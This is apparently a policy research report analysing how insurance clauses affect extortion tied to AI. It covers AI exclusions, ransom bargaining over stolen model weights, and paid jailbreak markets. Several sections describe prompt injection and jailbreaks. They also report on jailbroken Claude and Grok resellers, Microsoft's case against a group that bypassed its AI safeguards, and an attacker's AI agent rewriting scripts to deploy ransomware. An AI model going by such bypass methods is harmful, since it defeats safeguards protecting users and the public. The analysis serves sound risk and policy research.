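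*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and that the market for policies that explicitly cover it, still tiny, will grow as cyber insurance did. CSIS complains that insurers are withdrawing cover, and cites a Geneva Association analysis in which generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and has difficulty meeting five more. Both could be right at different times, since a policy that covers AI by not mentioning it does so only until the insurer adds an exclusion at renewal.

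### What the exclusions remove

The best-known AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for American insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three ISO amendments to general liability policies, which most businesses buy to cover claims that they injured people or damaged property (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to the separate cover for a company's products and finished work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

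All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. CG 40 47 would probably remove cover for the shop with the chatbot.

ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were filing more requests to use the exclusions. She said it may not be clear how widely insurers apply them until policies come up for renewal.

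W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". RAND interprets it as barring a claim against an executive for overstating what the company's AI can do, and a claim for failing to disclose that the company uses AI.

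AI exclusions also differ on whose use of AI triggers them. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that is limited to the use of generative AI "by the insured". Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* quotes another that applies to "any party including, but not limited to non-insured parties". Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to break into a company, and its shareholders sue the directors for neglecting security. The insurer could use the broader exclusion to refuse payment because the hacker used AI, but it could not use the narrower one, because the company itself used none. If most hackers come to use AI, the broader exclusion could remove much of the cover directors have for lawsuits after a cyberattack.

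All these exclusions apply to liability policies, which pay people who sue and the lawyers on the case. They don't affect the ransom cover in a cyber policy. Cyber insurers have mostly moved in the other direction. A broker quoted by Davis in *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* has seen some of them add wording confirming that they still intend to cover AI-related losses, and Beazley, one of Colonial's insurers, has confirmed that its cyber policies cover AI-driven attacks. So an insurer that adopts the ISO exclusions may stop paying people injured by a chatbot but still reimburse a policyholder for a ransom paid to a hacker who used one.

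### What the specialist policies cover

Some insurers sell cover written for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018 to AI vendors that guarantee their customers a certain level of performance. If a vendor guarantees that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent card payments and it catches only 85%, the vendor owes its customers compensation and Munich Re covers the cost.

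Newer firms sell liability policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Armilla, which works with Lloyd's insurers and offers up to $25 million of cover. It also lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, which offers up to $50 million and ties its policy to an audit. AIUC's public materials mention false statements by AI agents, copyright infringement and leaked data.

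Other insurers have added AI clauses to cyber policies. AXA XL's clause insures companies that build their own AI applications against poisoned training data, claims over the right to use training data, and violations of the European Union's AI Act. The cyber insurer Coalition covers security failures involving AI and money sent on fraudulent instructions, including those from a deepfake. Its separate deepfake endorsement pays for the response to a faked video or recording.

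RAND found no standalone AI policy filed in the admitted market, where state regulators license insurers and usually see the policy wording. Sellers place several of the specialist policies in the surplus-lines market, which is mostly exempt from those filing rules, so outsiders know these policies largely from sales material.

Leung and colleagues used such public material to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They could classify 461 of the 1,430 possible pairings, with 243 expressly covered, 127 silent or unclear, and 91 excluded. The 243 is an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though a claim would depend on the contract. Three people coded each pairing independently, which makes the coding more consistent but doesn't make the product pages more reliable.

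The 55 threats that Leung and colleagues consider include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read; jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer set it to refuse; and model extraction, copying a model by questioning it many times. Several products appear to cover each of these. Extortion isn't among the 55, probably because the security catalogues they used classify ways of attacking a system, and extortion is a way of making money from a successful attack.

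The comparison also leaves out third-party moral hazard, the possibility that insurance gives outsiders a reason to attack. Leung and colleagues judge whether a risk is insurable by six criteria, one of which is that the loss should not come from an intentional act. They treat poisoned training data as meeting this criterion because someone other than the policyholder intended the harm. Considering only the policyholder's intent is right for its own misconduct, such as exaggerating its AI to investors, which liability insurers have long refused to cover. But it leaves out the attacker's incentives.

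The largest AI developers may have relatively little insurance of any kind. According to EconoFact, an economics publication, they can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Such a company may be rich enough to pay an extortionist a large sum, but the money wouldn't necessarily come from an insurer.

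### Who receives the money

Who receives insurance money after a prompt injection attack depends on which losses are covered. If hidden instructions make a company's chatbot send customer records to a hacker, the customers may sue, investigators will bill the company, and the hacker may demand a ransom. Each of these costs falls under a different part of the policy, or under a different policy.

| Cover | Example of an AI loss | Who receives the money | What an attacker could gain |
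|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A chatbot's advice injures a customer | The injured person and the policyholder's lawyers | A payout, if he passes as an injured person |
| Performance guarantee | A model misses its promised accuracy | The vendor, to compensate its customers | Compensation, if he is a customer who causes or fakes the shortfall |
| Incident response | A faked video of the chief executive spreads online | Investigators, lawyers and publicists | Nothing directly |
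| Fraudulent transfer | A cloned voice persuades an employee to send money | The policyholder | Nothing more, since he already has the money |
| Lost business and data recovery | An attack shuts down an AI system | The policyholder and repair specialists | Nothing directly |
| Extortion | A hacker threatens to publish data taken through a chatbot | The policyholder, to replace the ransom | The ransom |

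Insurers replace money that criminals take through both fraud and extortion, but a policy can influence the victim's decision to pay more directly in extortion. An extortion victim knows that the money is going to a criminal and decides whether to pay partly based on what the policy will reimburse. A fraud victim thinks the payment is ordinary, so a policy gives them no reason to send more. In 2024, for example, a deepfake video call led an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to send fraudsters about $25 million. Insurance could still help fraudsters if it made companies careless about checking payments, for instance by not phoning the real executive.

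Specialist AI policies therefore offer extortionists little for now, because they mostly pay people harmed by AI or customers disappointed by it. That could change, as it did in cyber insurance, which added ransom cover later. If AI insurance develops as Abraham and Sharkey expect, its customers will likewise want help dealing with attackers as well as lawsuits.

### The extortion clause in an ordinary cyber policy

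An attacker can be paid even if the victim has no AI-specific insurance. Extortion clauses generally apply when someone demands money by threatening to attack the policyholder's computers or publish its confidential data, and the tool the attacker used is usually irrelevant. Beazley's guide to its own cyber policy quotes the clause, which covers the organisation's losses from an "extortion threat" first received during the policy period. A hacker who gets in with the help of an AI model, or through the victim's own AI assistant, can make such a threat as easily as one with a stolen password.

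*Policyholder Files Suit for Cyber Attack and Argues Endorsement Is Not*, from the law firm Taft, describes *Conesys v. Palomar*. A hacker put malicious code on Conesys's system and stopped its business. The company negotiated a ransom and paid it with its insurer's knowledge, then recovered most of its data. It says it lost millions of dollars on top of the ransom. The insurer applied an endorsement that sets a lower limit, or sublimit, for extortion threats, and Conesys sued. If such a sublimit applies only to the ransom, it should help hold demands down. If it also caps the payment for lost business after a threat, companies that refuse to pay a ransom get less cover, which makes refusing more expensive.

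Policyholders often have a duty to hide ransom cover. The standard cyber policy from ISO (2021) requires them to make every reasonable effort "not to divulge the existence of this coverage". This has the drawback that Perdikakis found in hidden policies. An insurer can't bring demands down by offering less ransom cover if attackers never see the change. The secrecy clause applies only to the extortion cover, so a company might still be able to show an attacker its cover for lost business, though the attacker would presumably suspect that it was hiding other cover.

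Silent cover can raise the ransom as well. Leung and colleagues note that it is unclear whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", the kind of event that triggers much of the coverage in a cyber policy. An attacker who hides instructions in an email for a company's AI assistant to follow doesn't need to break a password, so an insurer could argue that nobody broke in and refuse to pay for lost business. The extortion clause may be easier to satisfy, because it depends on a threat.

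Suppose refusing a ransom would cost a company $3 million, and its policy covers $3 million for those losses and $2 million for a ransom. If the company is sure the insurer will pay both, it will pay a ransom of at most $2 million. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the insurer will reject the claim for lost business, it expects only $1.5 million for those losses and will pay a ransom of up to $3.5 million. If it also has the same doubt about the ransom cover, it will pay up to $2.5 million. In both cases, doubt raises the amount an attacker can get, and the insurer could remove that doubt by stating in the policy that prompt injection counts as a break-in.

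A cyber policy can also cover a ransom without covering the value of the data the company is trying to recover. Beazley's data-recovery cover, according to its guide, excludes the value of lost data that is not restored. A company that loses its only copy of a dataset worth $4 million might have its specialists' bills paid but still bear the $4 million loss. With $1 million of ransom cover, it would be willing to pay up to $5 million for the data. Many AI companies depend on data and models that would be expensive to replace, so this gap may matter more to them than to the typical cyber insurance buyer.

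### How little is known about the losses

Insurers have very few records of AI losses, and fewer that would show whether an attacker received any money. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that companies rank AI as the second-biggest business risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but that it doesn't appear among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. Allianz thinks this is partly because of how insurers label claims. Confirmed AI losses remain fairly low, but insurers file many other AI losses under cyber, directors' and officers', or product liability, and most aren't set up to track AI's part in a claim.

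Allianz sorts AI losses into four types: harm that an AI system causes directly, losses such as lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI, crimes that AI makes easier, and disruption that lasts longer because a company depends on AI. Its example of the fourth type is a retailer that used AI to run its warehouses. When a cyber-related outage stopped the supply chain platform the AI ran on, staff went back to paper and picked the wrong products. An insurer would ordinarily record the retailer's loss as a cyber claim, as it would a ransom paid to a hacker who used AI to read the victim's files.

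The public databases of AI incidents and lawsuits that RAND examined don't show what insurers paid. In the incident database, 599 of 713 incidents involving generative AI, or 84%, concerned misinformation and deepfakes. In the lawsuit database, 150 of 249 cases concerned copyright or the way developers had trained their models. Victims of extortion also tend to keep quiet, so the databases probably miss the incidents most relevant to attackers' income. The FBI puts Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025, but that figure covers victims with and without insurance.

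The specialist insurers have too little experience to help. Leung and colleagues found no published record of claims over time for any of the AI insurance products they studied, and Armilla and AIUC had each been selling liability cover for less than two years. Their companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between the threats insurers offered to cover and the incidents that had occurred. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but no incident involved it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift is probably underreported because a model that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news, but the comparison suggests that insurers have chosen to cover threats they know how to price.

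Even a careful investigator may not be able to tell that AI was involved. Joani Green of S-RM warns that "traditional logs may not be enough to understand what happened" when an AI system was part of an incident, and companies that don't keep prompts and responses may have nothing else to examine. Allianz is working on a way to classify AI claims by cause across all its types of policy. To show whether attackers profit, the classification would also have to include the clause the insurer paid under, since if a hacker uses AI to steal data, the theft could lead to a lawsuit, a repair bill or a ransom.

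## Extortion over stolen, damaged or exposed AI models

Model extortion is a demand for money backed by a threat against an AI model or the data around it. A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An extortionist could threaten to do any of the following:

- leak the weights
- publish users' conversations with the model, or the data that trained it
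- leave a developer guessing which of its training data he has corrupted
- disable an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, on which a business depends
- publish a jailbreak that defeats the model's safeguards

### What extortionists have tried

In early 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI services, and Mercor confirmed that this attack had affected it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Its samples included two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, citing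 one unnamed person, reported in its newsletter that Mercor had paid the ransom. It added that the hackers might still release or sell the data.

TeamPCP then stole about 450 code repositories from Mistral, a French AI developer, in May. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group offered them to a single buyer for $25,000, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to leak them for free if nobody paid within a week. The group said the code covered training and running models. Mistral confirmed a breach but said the files weren't part of its core code and that the hackers hadn't reached its research systems or users' data.

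The closest case to a leak of model weights involved the drug company Novo Nordisk. The extortion group FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes from the company, including private AI models for drug discovery, and demanded $25 million. *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) dates the first contact to 1 June and the first leaks, after the company refused the demand, to 15 June. Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare providers, later reported that the group had leaked what it alleged were the company's AI and machine-learning files. Novo Nordisk confirmed that intruders had entered some internal systems and exposed clinical-trial data, but it did not confirm that they had taken everything FulcrumSec claimed.

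Another attacker tried to wreck models instead of stealing them. In July the security company Sysdig found ransomware that encrypts about 180 file types, including most common formats for model weights and training data. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, attributes it to an operator that uses an AI agent to carry out attacks. When a download failed, the agent took under five and a half minutes to write and correct six scripts that got the ransomware onto the server another way. Clark names no victim and reports no payment. The server was probably a decoy, since Sysdig had planted text on it for intruders to read.

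None of these attackers threatened to release the weights of a leading commercial model, claimed to have corrupted training data, hijacked an agent, or offered to keep a jailbreak secret. Victims seldom disclose ransom demands, so each of these may already have been tried. The decoy case comes closest to hijacking an agent, because encrypting a model also stops any agent that runs on it.

### What the victim would lose and what else the attacker could sell

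In Perdikakis's formula, a victim will pay at most b + M_r − M_b, where b is the harm from refusing, M_r is the ransom cover and M_b is the cover that pays if the victim refuses. The attacker won't normally accept less than s, what he would earn without a deal. The table gives rough estimates of b and s for model extortion, inferred from the cases and from how each threat works because nobody has measured these amounts.

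| Threat | What makes up b | s | Can the victim tell that paying worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak weights | Lost advantage over competitors, lawsuits over misuse | Possibly high | No |
| Publish conversations or training data | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers | Low to moderate | No |
| Conceal corrupted training data | Checking the data and retraining, if the claim is true | Near zero | Only in part |
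| Disable a model or agent | Lost business, repair, retraining | Near zero | Yes |
| Publish a jailbreak | Misuse and embarrassment until the developer fixes it | What a buyer would pay before the fix | No, but a fix ends the threat |

Backups don't help against the theft of weights. The developer still has its model, but it can't control who else runs it or check that the thief has deleted his copy. The thief may also have other buyers, such as a competitor, a government, or criminals who want a model whose safeguards they can remove. If one of them would pay $10 million, the formula implies that the developer must pay at least that much to reach a deal.

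That floor exists only if the thief gives up the sale when the developer pays. Because a file can be sold more than once, a thief who plans to take the ransom and sell the weights anyway loses nothing by accepting a small ransom, and a developer who suspects this has little reason to pay. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that code resembling the files stolen from Mistral went on sale again in September, when the company denied a second breach. Anyone who had paid $25,000 in May for sole possession might well not have kept it.

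The Mistral price is one of the few public clues to s. Sellers rarely ask for less than they expect to get, so TeamPCP's asking price of $25,000 for 450 repositories suggests that it expected little from other buyers. But the code may have had modest value, as Mistral's statement implies, and a leading developer's weights could sell for far more.

Claims Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion* (2026) reports that FulcrumSec was exploring private sales of the data but would rather publish it free, as "a more effective deterrent for future companies", evidently meaning that the leak would deter them from refusing to pay. A gang with many victims can therefore gain from a leak even when nobody will buy the files, because punishing one refusal may raise what the next victim pays. Perdikakis's formula, which covers a single attack, leaves this out.

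The threat to publish data is the easiest to study, because criminals have used it for years against companies of every kind. *Out of the Crypt* (Unit 42, 2026), a report by a security company's incident response arm on its own clients, found that encryption featured in 78% of the extortion cases it handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more. Some victims pay even when they haven't lost access to anything. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) cites a leaked chat and bitcoin records showing that an American government body paid a gang called Kairos $1 million to suppress stolen files. But *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that fewer victims of pure data theft now pay.

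A threat to leak material is empty if the material is already public. Grafana, which makes open-source monitoring software, refused to pay hackers who had stolen its code. Companies with proprietary secrets will find it harder to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code*. Developers that publish their weights are protected in the same way as Grafana, so their b for a weight leak is close to zero, though thieves could still threaten to publish their users' conversations.

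Clark estimates b for damaged models from the cost of rebuilding a company's customised model, which he puts at $75,000 to $500,000, including computing and engineers' time. The ransomware he describes could not copy data out, so s is near zero and the attacker would gain more from any ransom than from walking away. One run would encrypt every model on shared storage, and five models that cost $200,000 each to rebuild would bring b to $1 million. Recovery takes longer if the training data was on the same machine.

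Clark works for a company that sells protection against such attacks, and his claim that an organisation can't simply restore a trained model is too strong. A finished model is a file that is easy to copy. He explains more carefully that a backup returns the company to its last clean copy, so it loses any later training. A company that copies its models after each training run would lose little. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) correctly presents the figures as the cost of redoing the lost training.

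An extortionist who claims to have corrupted training data has to prove it, but if he points to the altered records, the developer can remove them. Without proof, the developer can't easily tell whether he is bluffing. A developer that would spend $5 million on retraining, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the claim is true, would pay at most $500,000, and less if it doubted that he would disclose every altered record.

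An attacker selling a jailbreak faces the same difficulty, and jailbreaks also lose value quickly. To show that his jailbreak works, he has to use it on the developer's model or describe it, and either may show the developer what to fix. Suppose publication would cause $200,000 of harm a day and the developer needs three days to block the method. Then b is $600,000, even if the jailbreak would otherwise have lasted much longer. The developer faces a much larger b if it can't fix the weakness, or if its weights are already on other people's machines, where it can't change the model. A fix also reduces what the attacker could earn from his outside option, which is selling the jailbreak to users.

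### One theft under different policies

The clauses of a policy can matter more than its size. In this example, which uses invented numbers, thieves copy an AI company's weights and its users' conversations and threaten to publish both. If the company refuses to pay, it will owe $20 million to people harmed by the leak, lose $6 million in business and response costs, and lose $4 million of goodwill that no insurer covers, so b is $30 million. The thieves could sell the files elsewhere for $2 million. They can read the policy, the company has plenty of cash, and everyone expects the thieves to keep their promises. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, before the premium.

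| Policy | M_r | M_b | Ransom | Paid by the insurer | Company's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ransom cover of $10 million | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Refusal cover for lost business and response | 0 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Liability cover of $20 million | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Liability cover and refusal cover | 0 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

As in the earlier examples, ransom cover adds $10 million to the ransom and leaves the company no better off. Liability cover lowers the ransom by $20 million, although it has no clause about extortion. It pays only if the leak injures people, so preventing the leak would save the insurer $20 million, and the company won't spend its own money to do that.

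This first result, that liability cover can act as refusal cover, is an inference. Perdikakis counts third-party costs in M_b and cites a report that the retailer Marks and Spencer had cover for both its own lost sales and its legal liabilities, but he doesn't separate liability cover from the rest or apply the point to AI. The Dutch payment records can't be used to test the inference because they don't separate one clause from another.

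The example assumed that thieves keep their word, which is least plausible when they have stolen model weights. Suppose instead that the company thinks there is an even chance that they will publish everything after it pays, and that its cover applies whenever the leak happens. Paying now prevents only half of the expected harm, so the uninsured company would pay at most $15 million. With $10 million of ransom cover it would pay up to $25 million, because that cover reimburses the ransom whether or not the thieves keep their word. Distrust therefore halves the most an uninsured company would pay, but cuts it by less than 40% for a company with ransom cover. Of the two kinds of cover, ransom cover distorts the price more when the thieves' promise is less credible. With both liability and refusal cover, the company would pay at most $2 million.

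### Legal penalties as leverage

Extortionists already use their victims' legal risks to put pressure on them. When FulcrumSec made its claims about Novo Nordisk's secrets, it called the company's security "absolutely catastrophic", which Uren reads as an attempt to interest class-action lawyers. Another gang, DragonForce, has told victims that it employs lawyers. The security company GuidePoint believes the gang wants victims to think it understands their reporting duties and their exposure to lawsuits. FulcrumSec also uses AI to write polished reports on its thefts for journalists and researchers, which plaintiffs' lawyers could also read.

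The formula shows why this might work. Suppose a law also fines the company in the example $15 million if personal data from its model become public, and no policy covers the fine. The uninsured company would pay up to $45 million instead of $30 million, and the company with liability and refusal cover would pay up to $19 million instead of $4 million. The second result, also an inference, is that stricter liability or larger fines give the extortionist more to threaten unless cover increases to match. Perdikakis includes fines under European data-protection law in b, so this probably already happens in ordinary ransomware attacks. None of the cases shows how much a threatened fine added to a payment.

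A penalty gives an extortionist leverage only if paying the ransom can prevent it. If a regulator fines the company for letting thieves in, the company owes the fine whether or not it pays the ransom, so the fine adds nothing to b unless the company hopes to hide the theft. If the fine applies only when the data become public, the extortionist can use all of it as leverage. Perdikakis writes that current rules require companies to tell consumers only if their data leak, which would make the cost of telling them leverage too. A legislator who wanted to punish careless developers without giving extortionists leverage could tie the penalty to the security lapse instead of the publication.

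Liability also gives companies a reason to guard their models, an effect the bargaining formula leaves out. Suppose one attempt in ten to steal the weights succeeds and the uninsured company would pay a $30 million ransom. The attacker then expects $3 million per attempt. If the new fine raises the ransom to $45 million but leads the company to halve the success rate, he expects $2.25 million. He is worse off as long as the rate falls by more than a third. Perdikakis cites a model by Ahnert and colleagues in which extortion itself may lead firms to improve their security, because ransomware shifts to the firm losses that ordinary data theft imposes mainly on consumers.

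Together, the two results suggest that liability and insurance should grow at the same rate. If the company in the example weren't liable to injured users, b and the ransom would both be $10 million. Liability without insurance raises the ransom to $30 million. Adding $20 million of cover brings it back to $10 million, so the extortionist gains nothing from the fully insured liability. Injured users would also be compensated if the leak happened.

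### Where the argument for liability cover is weakest

Actual policy limits may be too low for any of this to matter. The specialist AI liability policies go up to $25 million or $50 million. If a leak of a leading developer's weights would cost it $1 billion, a $50 million policy would cut the highest ransom it would pay by only 5%. Insurers may not offer much more. According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers can absorb one very large AI loss but can't readily price a failure at a single AI provider that harms many of the insurers' customers at once. A theft could cause such a failure. Competing AI labs shared Mercor as a supplier, for example, so one breach there could expose the secrets of all of them (The Next Web, 2026).

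Low limits on liability cover reduce the ransom even less when a company is short of cash. If the company in the example can raise only $8 million, the thieves will ask for $8 million whether it has no insurance or $20 million of liability cover, since it would be willing to pay at least $10 million either way. Cover lowers the ransom only once the liability limit, M_b, exceeds $22 million. Partial cover may help a company that has cash, but a start-up with little cash would need nearly complete cover to lower the ransom.

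A harder problem is that the insurer also has a reason to contribute to the ransom. With $20 million of liability cover, the company will pay up to $10 million to prevent a leak, and its insurer would gain by adding up to $20 million. If they pool their money, the thieves can again get $30 million, so the cover protects the company's money without lowering the ransom. Liability cover works as refusal cover only if the insurer has committed in advance to contribute little or nothing, and the thieves believe it. That commitment is hard to keep when paying $12 million would spare the insurer a $20 million bill. As with ordinary ransomware, an insurer with many such customers has more reason to keep it.

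Some of a victim's losses aren't insurable. Mercor lost its work for Meta because of the breach, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, and a liability policy doesn't replace a lost customer. Mercor nonetheless told investors by July that it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice its October figure. This is weak evidence that the damage was small, because investors may have expected its other business to grow. Liability cover would have applied to the lawsuits that followed the breach. By April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over exposed personal information and its handling of contractors' data, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

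In the example, the $4 million of goodwill can't be insured, and even the best policy can't bring the ransom below that amount. Any insurance would give little bargaining help to a company that mostly stands to lose its reputation. But reputational loss counts towards b only while paying can still prevent it. Once a gang has posted samples and written to journalists, customers know about the theft, and paying can't undo that. FulcrumSec's publicity therefore gives its current victim less reason to pay, though it may frighten the next one.

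Insurance could also make the company careless, so that thieves succeed more often. If the company has both covers, the ransom falls from $30 million to $4 million, and the thieves' success rate would have to rise from, say, 10% to 75% for them to earn as much as before. Carelessness on that scale seems unlikely. If the company had only $10 million of liability cover, the ransom would be $20 million, and a rise from 10% to 15% would be enough. Carelessness can also push the harm past the policy's limits, as untested backups did in the earlier example. An AI company could do this by keeping old conversations it no longer needs.

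Stolen weights that a criminal sells or publishes can also injure people, even if the ransom was small, and a company with less to fear from a theft may let more thefts happen. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes how the effects of a theft from one AI supplier spread. Fireworks, which hosts AI systems for other companies, reported two breaches in October. Hackers took customers' credentials in the first and accessed material that included datasets and other AI data in the second. The workplace software company Notion then had to tell some of its own customers that the breaches had affected them. An insurer that expects to pay those customers has a reason to ask how Fireworks guards its machines, while an insurer that covers only ransoms has no such reason unless someone demands a ransom.

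## Paid jailbreaks, bounties and staged claims

An extortionist can threaten to publish a jailbreak, but most people who sell jailbreaks earn their money from users. They want the developer to know as little as possible, because a fix would ruin their product. Whether insurance could support this trade depends on whether any of an insurer's money can reach the sellers.

### Who sells, who buys and what it earns

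Microsoft exposed one such business by suing it. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group it calls Storm-2139 consisted of creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users. Members collected login details that Microsoft's customers had left exposed online and used them to reach its AI services. They bypassed the safeguards and resold access, with instructions. Many users wanted sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, won a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

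Some customers may have wanted a cheaper service rather than forbidden content. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) lists seven users, three of whom gained access but don't appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Other dealers sell only discounted access. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found access on sale at 70% to 90% below the official price, and one reseller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. Google's analysts saw discounts of up to 97%, and some sellers replaced any account the AI company banned, according to ifeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

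This side of the market is growing fast. Hou, Wang and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access for other uses, 93% of them created in 2026 (*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, 2026). But a reseller's customer usually gets the ordinary model with its safeguards on. Feldman describes resellers in Beijing whose customers want Claude and ChatGPT because the developers don't offer them in China (*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Figures for stolen or resold access are therefore a poor guide to the size of the jailbreak trade.

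Buyers usually get jailbreaks as part of a subscription. Kriminal.ai, a chatbot advertised to criminals, resells jailbroken access to Grok on a public website with five price levels, according to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

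Other sellers use open models instead of jailbreaks. Anyone can download an open model's weights and remove its safeguards, and the vendor can't patch that copy as it could a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, which costs $35 to $75 a month on a criminal forum and somewhat less on its own website. Sophos, which found it, thinks with low confidence that it runs on Alibaba's open Qwen model.

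The best evidence on earnings comes from the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the code. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The service ran an ordinary open model from Mistral, instructed to act as if it had no restrictions, and the advertised hacking functions didn't exist. Similar services cost $60 to $700. If each of the 200 had bought once at those prices, the owner would have taken between $12,000 and $140,000. Even $140,000 is less than a fifth of the average ransom that insured Dutch victims paid.

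Some services earn far more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Muah.AI, an adult companion app built on uncensored models, had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If half of them paid, it took in about $140,000 a month. But the paper also found more than 11,000 uncensored models available to download, and experienced forum members teaching newcomers to build their own versions of the paid services. These free substitutes limit the price of a jailbreak. The Russian researchers estimate that open models match closed ones at hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, so a jailbreak is worth most against the newest models.

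Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the market as volatile and full of scams, though the demand is real. All these figures come from companies that sell security or from researchers who see only what sellers advertise or leak, so they would not include a successful private dealer.

### Where an insurer's money could enter

Suppose a customer pays $55 for a month's access to a chatbot without safeguards and uses it to write a scam email. Insurers may compensate the victim, but they pay the seller nothing, and he would have earned the same $55 if nobody had insurance.

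Insurance may help the thieves who supply stolen access, but only indirectly. Kirk reports that a software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had never authorised, and that an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million. A thief who resold the architect's usage at 70% to 90% off would have made $2,500 to $7,500. If a cyber policy repaid the bill, the money would go to the AI provider rather than the thief. But an account holder who expects his insurer to pay may not cap his spending or replace exposed keys, which would give thieves more to sell.

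A jailbreak dealer can receive an insurer's money directly only by doing something other than selling to users. He can extort the developer for a ransom that the developer's insurance policy reimburses, take a reward for keeping quiet, or help cause a harm for which someone then claims compensation.

### Bounties and hush money

Many software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws through bug bounties, and some AI developers have extended these to jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak (one that works on many requests) against its safeguards on weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI offered the same sum to the first approved applicant who used a single method to get answers to all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry. Applicants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google launched a bounty scheme for AI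 products that October, but it didn't pay for jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product.

A developer sets a bounty before anyone has found anything, and the amount doesn't depend on what a leak would cost the developer. An extortionist's demand does depend on that cost, and it can also rise with the developer's ransom cover. A developer with $10 million of ransom cover may therefore face a larger ransom demand than one with none, but the cover gives it no reason to offer a larger bounty.

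In 2016 Uber paid extortionists and called the payment a bounty. That November, two hackers told the company that they had copied its data, which covered 57 million riders and drivers, and asked for at least $100,000. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty scheme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements stating, falsely, that they had not taken or stored any data. Uber didn't tell the Federal Trade Commission about the breach, although the commission was already investigating the company over an earlier one.

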